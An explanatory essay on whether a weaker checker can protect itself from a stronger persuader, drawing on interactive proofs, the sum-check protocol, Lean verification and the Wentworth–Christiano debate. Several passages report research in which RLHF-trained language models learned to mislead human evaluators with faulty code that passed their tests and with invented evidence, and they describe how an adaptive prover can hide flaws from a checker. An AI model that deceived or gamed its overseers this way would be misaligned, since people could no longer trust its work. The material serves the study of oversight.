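# Can a weaker mind protect itself from a stronger one by checking its arguments?

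## What does it mean to protect oneself by checking an argument?

People often have to decide whether to believe somebody who knows more than they do. A juror listens to an expert witness, an investor reads a prospectus written by a bank's lawyers, and a tenant asks a chatbot whether a clause in her lease binds her. The better informed party may be honest, mistaken or out to mislead, and the other party cannot redo the work to find out which. One defence, open to anyone who can follow a chain of reasoning, is to check the argument step by step and accept the conclusion only if every step holds. Computer scientists have studied this defence as a problem about proofs, philosophers have asked when an argument obliges someone to believe its conclusion, and psychologists have observed how people respond to skilled persuaders.

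In formal work, the party that argues for a claim is called the prover, and the party with fewer resources that must accept or reject it is called the verifier. In ordinary settings, "persuader" and "checker" are plainer terms. The checking strategy is to accept a conclusion only after checking every step that leads to it. A step that the checker does not understand counts as failed, so not finding a flaw is not enough reason to accept the conclusion. A commenter on *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes understanding an argument from being unable to counter it, and warns that people who believe whatever they cannot counter are open to manipulation.

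### What the stronger party has more of

A prover can be stronger than a checker in several ways, and checking helps against some of them more than others. A prover who reasons better can find inferences that the checker would never have found. Having more time has much the same effect. Someone of ordinary ability who has worked on a case for a month can out-argue a cleverer person who first heard of it this morning. The checker can counter both advantages, at least in principle, by asking the prover to break a long inference into short ones.

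Information about the world is harder to check, since the checker can't use logic alone to find out whether a fact she has never heard of is true. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review research on persuasion by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They point out that few people understand how the greenhouse effect works, so a model can shift attitudes to climate change by explaining it. They also cite an experiment in which models weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, partly because the models had information about obscure variants of those theories and the replies to them. The conclusions in both examples are true, but a persuader could use the same breadth of knowledge to argue for a false one, and the listener would hear a stream of unfamiliar facts in either case.

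A persuader who can model what the checker believes and fears can also fit the argument to her, although Jones and Bergen note that some studies find only a limited gain from tailoring messages to individuals. Speed is an advantage separate from the quality of the arguments. A prover who writes a hundred pages while the checker reads one can use up her time without producing a good argument, and repetition alone makes some claims more believable. Finally, the party that speaks chooses what to say. A chatbot can hold information back until the conversation has revealed how best to present it. Even a checker who reasons as well as the prover lacks this advantage, because it does not depend on intelligence.

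### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Argument is only one way to change what somebody believes or does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her reasons, but they haven't persuaded her. If he is unwilling to use force, he can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes the option look better than it is.

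Persuasion, in the broad sense that Jones and Bergen adopt, is influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that she could in principle resist. It includes both Irving's honest reasons and his tricks. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning instead of giving her reasons. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, through false statements or a misleading choice of true ones. Jones and Bergen treat deception as a kind of manipulation and don't require it to be deliberate, because it is disputed whether a language model intends anything. Coercion controls what someone does by force or threats, and it can make Tonya comply without changing her opinion.

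These distinctions matter because checking applies to arguments. Tonya can look up Irving's exaggerations because they are claims, but his charm and the guilt he arouses give her no reasoning to check. Real attempts at influence mix claims with appeals like these. Jones and Bergen doubt that a sharp line separates rational persuasion from manipulation, and their example is the selective use of facts, which could count as either.

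### The argument that checking protects

The optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. To argue someone into a falsehood, a prover must present an argument whose conclusion is false.
2. Every argument with a false conclusion has a false premise or an invalid step.
3. Confirming a premise or a step takes much less ability than finding the argument.
4. A checker can therefore examine every part of an argument that she could never have found, and withhold belief if any part fails or remains unclear to her.
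5. So no prover, however able, can argue her into a falsehood.

Factoring is a standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996) recalls a school mathematics contest that gave its author five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to about 90 in that time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, began dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt, while someone given both factors by a stranger can check them with one multiplication. The check works whether the stranger is a genius or a liar. If he had offered 81 × 99, the product would have been 8019, which shows that the factors are wrong.

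The example favours the optimist because the stranger's claim can be checked with one multiplication. Suppose the stranger says instead that 8053 has no factors other than 1 and itself. This is true, but there is no pair of numbers to multiply, so a checker who knows only school arithmetic must divide by all twenty-four primes up to 89 before she can agree. The premise that checking is easy holds for claims that come with a short confirmation. The P versus NP problem in computer science concerns how far the gap between finding and checking extends.

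There is also some psychological support for the premise. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber according to which people tend to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than at scrutinizing their own. The LessWrong commenter goes further and claims to be able to "knock down false arguments given by someone who is significantly smarter than me" by asking the right questions, so long as the smarter person may not fabricate evidence. That condition narrows the claim considerably, because it excludes invented facts and leaves mainly the advantages in reasoning power and time, which checking handles best. It also does not stop a persuader from picking among true facts.

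### The argument that checking fails

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that the checker faces an argument somebody selected.

1. For almost any conclusion there are very many arguments a prover could offer, and the prover chooses which one the checker hears.
2. Every real checker overlooks some flaws.
3. A prover who is able enough, and who knows the checker well enough, can search for an argument whose flaw she will overlook.
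4. The prover can also influence her by means that involve no argument.
5. So the fact that an argument survived her check says little about its conclusion, and it says less the stronger the prover is.

How well checking protects someone depends mostly on whether the other side can search for a faulty argument that she will accept. Imagine a checker who overlooks one flaw in a thousand. If the people she checks make only honest mistakes, a faulty argument gets past her once in a thousand times. But a prover who can predict which flaws she overlooks, and can build an argument around one of them, may fool the same checker every time. Her average error rate describes only her performance on arguments that nobody chose with her in mind. Zhang and colleagues stress, in their analysis of people questioning a language model, that a success rate averaged over participants or tasks does not establish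 how reliable the checker is against an adaptive prover, which might give accurate answers in a form that makes them harder to check.

The search need not involve any insight into the checker, either. Jones and Bergen describe how developers could train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when people agree with its outputs. Such training could find weak points in epistemic vigilance (the mental habits people use to judge whether to trust a speaker and a message) that the developers themselves do not understand. Jones and Bergen present this as a possibility, and they also allow that models may add little to what advertisers and campaigners already do.

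Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the same forum, has stated the worry in its general form. In a passage quoted in *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay marked as speculation, Dai imagines systems into which a user enters any conclusion and a target audience, and "the system will give you the most convincing arguments for it". People could then no longer take part in discussions without putting their own values at risk. If such a system worked equally well for true and false conclusions, a listener could not treat being convinced as evidence that a conclusion was true. However, the pessimist has not shown that such a system is possible. Premise 3 assumes that, for the conclusion in question and this checker, an argument with a hidden flaw exists and the prover can find it. Some false claims have no such argument. For example, 8053 is prime, so a careful person with a pencil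 would reject any pair of smaller whole numbers offered as its factors.

### The price of never being fooled

To compare the two arguments, we need a measure of protection, and the theory of proofs has two, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the checker accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) calls accepting a false claim a soundness error and rejecting an honest proof of a true claim a completeness error. Logicians use the two words differently, as *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes. They call a logical system sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it proves everything true, and neither property concerns a fallible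 checker.

A person who rejects every claim is perfectly sound, because no prover can fool her, and she needs no intelligence to do this. But she also learns nothing from anyone, so her completeness is zero. A person who accepts every claim has perfect completeness and no soundness. A strict enough checker is always safe, so a defence of the checking strategy must also account for how many true claims she rejects.

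In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study programs that learn to check reasoning step by step. They observe that a checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that is even slightly doubtful. In some of their cases, allowing one more wrong acceptance avoids arbitrarily many wrong rejections. Similarly, *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) notes that no general method of analysing programs can be both sound and complete, which follows from Rice's theorem (1953), so a sound verifier may have to reject programs that work. Even when it approves a program, it shows only that the program meets the written specification, which may omit something the user wanted.

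Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the trade-off for a checker who makes mistakes. Each check, if she carries it out correctly, catches a false claim at least 80 percent of the time. She carries out the first check correctly with probability 98.5 percent, and this probability falls by a tenth of a percentage point with each further check. She accepts the claim only if it passes every check, and she wants to accept a false claim at most 10 percent of the time and reject a true one at most 20 percent of the time. One check is too few to guarantee the first target, while any number from two to eleven guarantees both. With twelve, her accumulated mistakes may lead her to reject a true claim more than 20 percent of the time.

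With weak checks, there may be no number of tests that both catches faulty work reliably and lets good work pass. For example, a conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, of which a faulty schedule might violate only one. The organizer tests requirements at random and carries out each test correctly nine times in ten. Zhang and colleagues calculate that she needs more than 300 passed tests to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 percent. If each of her mistakes made a good schedule fail, a good schedule would almost never pass that many. The figures are illustrative assumptions, and the study involved no human reviewers.

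For some claims, a checker can almost entirely avoid the trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* sets out protocols for six families of computational claims, and each accepts a false claim with probability below one in eight million. Five never reject an honest proof, and the sixth does so less than once in ten billion times. Nobody has such a protocol for most of medicine, history and politics, so a person who believed only what passed tests this reliable would have to suspend judgment on most of those subjects.

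At the other extreme, a checker who lacks the competence to judge the arguments loses both soundness and completeness. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports this for language models that question other language models near the limit of their competence: they reject good arguments, fail to catch bad ones, and perform close to chance. Zhang and colleagues give figures for one pair, in which the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model accepted 15 percent of the wrong initial answers and 67 percent of the right ones. On the harder questions of another test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong ones and 25 percent of the right ones. The larger model was not told to deceive in these runs.

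Letting an arguer try again after each rejection makes wrongful rejections less harmful, as Balcan and colleagues note for programs that generate reasoning. But it also gives a deceiver more chances to get a falsehood through. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, a deceiver with fourteen attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a single review of one fixed claim, and they say it does not control the error over repeated rounds of revision.

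### Where the two arguments part

The optimist and the pessimist agree that any argument for a falsehood contains a flaw, and that a checker who never erred and heard only arguments would be safe. For checkers who do err, they disagree first about how much work it takes to find the flaw. The optimist supposes the checker can manage this work however clever the prover is, while the pessimist supposes a clever prover can make it too much for the checker. If the pessimist is right about an argument heard on its own, the checker might still protect itself by asking well-chosen questions or by hearing a second expert who gains from exposing the first.

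The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about how well checking each step protects a person. She can confirm every statement she is given and still be misled if someone chose the statements to mislead her. If she suspects a flaw in an argument but can't find one, the optimist says she should accept the argument as long as she has confirmed every step, while the pessimist thinks her suspicion of the speaker may be the better guide.

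The remaining dispute is about facts. The checking strategy describes what people could do, and experiments are needed to show how far they do it when facing a more capable persuader. It is also unclear how much of a persuader's influence comes from arguments. If most of it comes from charm, repetition and misplaced trust, then even checking arguments very well protects a person against only one kind of influence.

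## Is checking an argument easier than producing one?

The optimist's case depends on the premise that confirming a step takes much less ability than finding the argument. Computer scientists have made a version of this premise precise, and it holds for a large class of claims. But a checker who faces a deceiver also needs the checking to be within her own ability, and it can be far easier than finding the argument yet still too hard for her.

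### Claims with a short certificate

Suppose a couple planning a wedding lists every pair of guests who can't stand each other, and wants to seat everyone at two tables, each as large as needed, without putting any such pair together. A simple method shows whether this is possible. They seat one guest at the first table, that guest's enemies at the second, their enemies at the first, and so on, starting again with anyone left over. If two enemies end up at the same table, no plan will work. Computer scientists place this question in the class P, which contains the yes-or-no questions that some method always answers quickly, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the question's length.

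With three tables, there are 3⁶⁰ ways to seat sixty guests, about 4 × 10²⁸. Clever methods skip most of them, but every known method becomes hopelessly slow on some lists. But if a wedding planner hands the couple a finished plan, they can check it by looking at no more than 1,770 pairs of guests. The plan is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. NP is the class of questions for which every yes answer has such a certificate. Wei gives sudoku and crossword puzzles as similar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives an extreme case from factoring. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

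Now suppose the planner reports that no acceptable seating exists. The class co-NP contains the reversed questions, such as "Is it impossible to seat these guests?" A no answer to such a question has a short certificate (here, a seating plan that works), but a yes answer may not. With two tables, the planner can still prove impossibility by pointing to a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom dislikes the next. With three tables, four guests who all dislike one another would prove it. However, some impossible guest lists contain no such foursome, and nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every impossible list. Most computer scientists suspect that none exists. An interactive proof, in which the verifier questions the prover, can still establish some claims of this kind.

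What counts as a short certificate also depends on how much mathematics the checker knows. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime, including 8053, has a short certificate that readers who know some number theory can check.

Many claims that matter to people's safety resemble the planner's report of impossibility. Examples are the claim that a program has no hole that lets a thief in, or that a lease has no clause that lets the landlord raise the rent. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but there may be no comparably short proof that it is true.

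### What P ≠ NP would settle

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. A proof would show that no method solves the three-table problem quickly for every list, even though checking a plan is always quick. That would confirm that finding a solution can be much harder than checking one, but only in a narrow sense.

A proof that P ≠ NP would concern worst cases, so seating the guests at every actual wedding might still be easy. It wouldn't show that factoring Cook's numbers is hard either, because nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP. The proof would also cover only questions where a rule fixed in advance determines what counts as a correct answer, and it would assume a checker who makes no mistakes. NP contains only questions whose yes answers are easy to check, so the proof wouldn't show that most questions people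 care about have this property.

The couple's protection does not depend on P ≠ NP. If no acceptable seating exists, every plan the planner offers will fail their check, however clever he is. If P equalled NP, finding a plan might be easy enough that they wouldn't need him, but whether he could fool them would still depend on how hard a plan is to check.

### Wentworth and Christiano

AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how much easier it is, outside formal puzzles, to check work than to produce it. Both care about the answer because people may want to give difficult research to AI systems and check the results.

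Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, since it can just print a single word and end. But no method can decide for every program whether it halts, because one could always write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. *Computability and Complexity*, an online tutorial, points out that the question can be very difficult even for a simple program.

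For any trustworthy set of axioms, some truths about programs have no proof of any length. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, by the blogger pron, sketches the argument. If one such set could prove every truth about which programs halt, someone could list its theorems one by one until the answer for any given program turned up. That would be a general method for deciding whether a program halts, and no such method can exist. So a checker who insists on proof from fixed axioms must withhold belief from some truths.

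Christiano replied that Wentworth's example compares two different tasks. The writer can choose a program that obviously halts, while the checker has to judge whatever program he is given. Similarly, it's easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches, and hard to tell that a pile is over six inches when it exceeds that by a ten-millionth of an inch. But the person judging can ask for a taller pile. In the same way, a checker who asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for another.

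The checking strategy is to send unclear work back, which is useful to the checker only if the other party can produce a version plain enough for her to follow. A programmer asked for "a program that halts" can always write one that plain, but a doctor with a difficult diagnosis might not be able to make it plain enough.

The checker must also notice that the work is unclear. Wentworth objected that an adversary looks for work that only seems clear, so the checker never thinks of sending it back. Christiano accepted that attackers have an advantage, because they can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to inspect everything. But he argued that a flaw is usually quick to confirm once somebody points to it. He looked at results from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained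 them. Similarly, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed a map on which Kempe's method failed.

Wentworth answered that people rarely notice flaws that nobody can confirm, so the absence of such flaws from the record is weak evidence. Christiano thought this could be tested, for instance by looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. A participant in the exchange raised the harder problem that confirming and fixing flaws one by one never shows that none are left.

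The planner's report of impossibility raises the same difficulty. Christiano's reply also needs someone honest who can find the flaw, and nobody can do that with reasonable effort when the argument is obfuscated.

The two also differ over work whose requirements nobody can write down. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, claims that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find defects he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. When he shops for a refrigerator, he can't write down a test that identifies the one that best serves his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. Outsourced code raises a similar problem,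 because stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it.

Several commenters objected. One pointed out that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all, so NP has no bearing on it. Another observed that he can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A third accused Wentworth of arguing against "verification is easy" when the claim was "verification is easier than generation". Hidden defects in a refrigerator count against the second claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Some commenters also said Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view.

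Christiano has the better case on whether checking is easier than producing. Buyers, editors and employers often benefit from work they could not have done, and the halting example does not count against this, because they can refuse work they don't understand. But Wentworth's reply to his critics still holds, that a single property can prevent safe delegation if it is both necessary and hard to check. Someone buying a bottle can test for leaks in seconds but can't see whether the plastic sheds something harmful. A manufacturer who wanted to cheat her would use cheaper plastic, so her skill at finding leaks would not protect her.

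### Errors over a hundred steps

A long argument gives a fallible checker many chances to err. If she has a 99 percent chance of judging each step correctly, and her errors are independent, her chance of judging all the steps in a 100-step argument correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 95 percent chance of checking 100 steps without a mistake, she would need a 99.95 percent chance of judging each one correctly.

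Under the checking strategy, however, these mistakes hurt honest provers most. If all 100 steps are valid, a single misjudgment makes her reject the argument, which happens 63 percent of the time. If exactly one step is invalid, she accepts the argument only if she misses that step and judges the other 99 correctly, which happens less than half of one percent of the time. She can do better by independently rechecking every step that seemed to fail and relying on the second judgment. She then accepts the honest argument about 99 percent of the time and the flawed one about 2 percent of the time.

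These figures assume that the flaw is in a random step. Suppose 2 percent of steps involve conditional probability, and the checker judges those correctly only half the time but always judges the rest correctly. Her average reliability is still 99 percent. On a first look, she misses a flaw in a random step 1 percent of the time, but a prover who knows her weakness can put the flaw in a step about conditional probability, where she misses it half the time. If she is applying a misconception rather than guessing, a second look won't help because she will make the same mistake again, and a colleague with the same training may make it too.

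### A test on people with little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can find such weaknesses. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a language model for outputs that people approve of. Developers usually use an automatic score that imitates people's judgments. The researchers compared how well people judged the models' outputs before and after training. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone.

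In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They saw the model's answer, its argument and the passage. The passage was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers trained the reading model once with a score based on judgments of similar answers and once with a score based on general preferences between chatbot responses.

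| Task and training score | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific score | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general score | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. After the models were trained with the task-specific score, evaluators in the reading task did worse than chance.

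The programming results show how this can happen without any insight into the checker. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. The trained model then produced faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, although it had never seen those tests. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on testing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

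Later work has cast doubt on part of this study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training for the reading task, the software cut off the passages so early that the model usually could not have known the answer, and the automatic score was calculated without the passage. When they corrected these problems in one experiment, the score and the model's accuracy rose together, but they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original researchers replied that such cuts are common in practice and that scoring without the passage imitates judges who have no time to read it.

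The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about checkers less, because the evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from models trained to satisfy a crude imitation of human judgment. A model could learn to make its outputs convincing even when it could not learn to make them correct. However, the models were small, Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, and the evaluators could not question the model.

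### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can check a proof without getting tired. In the programming language Lean, people write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The word "sorry" marks a step that the writer has left unproved. If a proof has no such gaps and adds no axioms of its own, and if Lean works correctly, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, however clever or dishonest the prover was.

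OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 shows how formal proofs help a checker. In February the company released proofs in ordinary prose and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In August it published ten results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs, with no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The accompanying manuscript ran to 249 pages.

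A much larger release followed in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company has released Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. For the rest, readers have to check long arguments in prose, and OpenAI has said that some may contain errors. A mathematician who reviewed one manuscript a week would need almost fourteen years to finish them all. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

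Even with a complete Lean proof, someone must judge whether the formal statement means what readers think it means. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because a statement about all such primes is true when there are none. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. Subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may not have its usual meaning. Specialists write such misleading statements by accident. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, ask contributors on its Reservoir page to report and correct "misformalisations".

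A deceptive prover would have good reason to put the flaw in the formal statement, since Lean checks everything else. A checker would therefore be safer if she, or someone she trusted, wrote the statement before the prover began. In OpenAI's August results, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, according to the OpenAI account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Mathematicians can often write the statement in a few lines, using definitions that others have already examined. The statement for outsourced software may be as long as the program, and nobody knows how to write one for the tenant's question about her lease.

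The checking program could also be faulty. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that a proof deserves only as much trust as whatever checked it, which itself needs checking, and so on forever. A program that verifies itself doesn't solve this problem, because an error might cause it to approve itself wrongly. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can increase confidence but never reach certainty.

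Checking is still useful despite the regress, because soundness requires only that errors be improbable. A second, independently written program can recheck a Lean proof, and the two programs are unlikely to share an accidental bug. A capable prover could still search for a bug that they do share, just as it could search for a person's misconceptions. But a bug that let someone prove a false theorem would usually also let others prove that 0 equals 1, and anyone who saw the checker accept that proof would know it was broken.

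## Can a weak checker safely question a much stronger party?

The planner who reports that no three-table seating exists may have no short certificate to give the couple, but they can still question him. If they choose their questions at random in the right way, they will almost always catch a false report, even if he can do any calculation instantly. Computer scientists have proved this, but the proof relies on conditions that most conversations don't meet.

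### Questions the prover cannot foresee

Suppose a sommelier says that two white wines taste different, but his customer can't tell them apart. Out of his sight, she tosses a coin to decide which bottle to pour from, and asks him to name the wine in the glass. If he can taste the difference, he is right every time. If both bottles hold the same wine, the glass holds that wine however the coin lands, so he has a one in two chance of being right, however good his palate is. By guessing, he would name twenty glasses in a row correctly about once in a million attempts.

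In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff turned exchanges of this kind into a new definition of proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier must ask questions as well as read, and she may have a tiny chance of accepting a false statement. Her work grows no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length, while the prover can do any amount of work. The chance of error comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, so soundness, the limit on that chance, holds for any prover, even one who has studied her for years.

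Without the coin tosses, questioning would add very little. A prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier would learn no more from reading it than from a short certificate.

In the wine test, the coin must stay hidden until the sommelier has answered. In other protocols, the verifier can announce each random choice as soon as she makes it, because the prover has already committed to the statement it will test. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any claim with an interactive proof using hidden coins also has one using announced coins. In both kinds of protocol, the prover must not know the next toss in advance.

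### Checking a sum without adding it up

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to question a prover about a sum too long for the verifier to add up. You can work a small example of their sum-check protocol by hand. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so each number is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 101. For example, 154 becomes 53.

Take the formula g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂. The prover claims that its values add up to 5 over the four inputs in which x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. This is true, since the values are 0, 0, 2 and 3. The verifier could easily add these herself, but suppose she can't.

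In round one, the prover sums g over x₂ only, leaving x₁ as an unknown X. He gets g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 3X = 5X and sends her this line. She puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 0 and 5, and confirms that they add up to 5. Then she picks a random challenge from 0 to 100, say 7, where the line equals 35. The prover must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35.

In round two, he sends g(7, X) = 14 + 7X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 21, which add up to 35 as they should. She picks a second random challenge, say 20, where the line gives 154, which is 53 modulo 101. Both variables now have values, so she computes g(7, 20) from the formula herself, gets 53, and accepts.

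A prover who claims the sum is 6 can't send 5X in round one, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. He has to send another line, such as 6X.

| Step | True claim (5) | False claim (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Line sent in round one | 5X | 6X |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Its value at the challenge 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Line sent in round two | 14 + 7X | 14 + 14X |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 14 + 21 = 35 | 14 + 28 = 42 |
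| Its value at the challenge 20 | 53 | 92 |
| Verifier's own value of g(7, 20) | 53, so she accepts | 53, so she rejects |

The cheat passes every check except the last. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so whatever false line he sends in round one, at most one of the 101 possible challenges leaves him with a true claim to defend. After any other challenge he must defend a new false claim, and he gets one more chance in 101 in round two. He therefore escapes with probability at most about 2/101, or just under 2 percent. If the verifier runs the protocol three times with fresh challenges, his chance of escaping every time is below one in 100,000.

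If he knew the first challenge would be 7, he could send 86 + 36X. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 208, which is 6 modulo 101, and its value at 7 is 338, which is 35. He could then tell the truth for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

The verifier saves much work when the sum is long. With 60 variables there are more than a billion billion inputs, but she needs only 60 rounds. In general, if the formula has n variables, none raised to a power higher than d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the cheat's chance of success is at most nd/p. She can make that as small as she likes by choosing a large enough prime.

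The couple can use the protocol because they can turn their question into a sum. They give each of the sixty guests two variables, whose values identify that guest's table. They then multiply one factor for each pair of enemies and one for each guest to get a formula that equals 1 for every plan that keeps enemies apart and 0 for every other choice of values. Adding up the formula over all choices counts the acceptable plans, so the planner's report becomes the claim that this sum is 0. The questioning takes 120 rounds, and at the end the couple multiply at most 1,830 numbers. If they do the arithmetic modulo a forty-digit prime, a lying planner has less than a one in a billion billion billion chance of going undetected.

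### How far questioning reaches

Adi Shamir extended the technique to a much larger class of claims. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have an interactive proof (IP) are exactly those that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end after a moderate number of moves. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so writing it out could take more paper than exists. A verifier with modest computing power can still become almost certain that a winning strategy exists by questioning someone who claims to know.

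Shamir's theorem doesn't assume that P and NP differ, or that any problem is too hard for the prover. For claims in this class, the optimist in the opening argument is right, because a stronger deceiver has no better chance of fooling the checker.

A wider gap does matter for completeness. To answer the couple's first question honestly, the planner has to add up an enormous number of terms, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for every guest list. An honest planner with an ordinary computer might know that no seating exists and still be unable to answer the couple's questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a way around this for more modest claims. In a "doubly efficient" protocol, the honest prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less, while soundness still holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Such protocols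 exist for many long calculations that the prover could carry out.

An interactive proof can also convince someone without explaining anything to her. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the 1989 journal version of their paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff observe that a proof usually contains more knowledge than the fact that the theorem is true, and they define zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey only that fact. The wine test comes close to zero knowledge, since the customer learns that the wines differ but not how. Under the checking strategy, she had to reject any step she didn't understand. In the wine test, she has to understand why the test works, but she doesn't need to understand wine.

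### Proofs, "arguments" and spot checks

Cryptographers call a protocol a "proof" if it is sound against any prover, and an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. This sense of "argument" is unrelated to the everyday one. A typical cryptographic argument relies on a hash function, which turns a long file into a short fingerprint. The prover sends the fingerprint before hearing any questions. This commits him to one file, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one and switch files after hearing the questions.

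As Chen and colleagues put it, cryptographic arguments trade security for efficiency, and some kinds are already in wide use. But to rely on them, the verifier must judge what the stronger party cannot compute. A prover who had found a way to forge fingerprints would have no reason to say so. The verifier's best evidence is that many capable people have publicly tried and failed to break the functions that produce the fingerprints.

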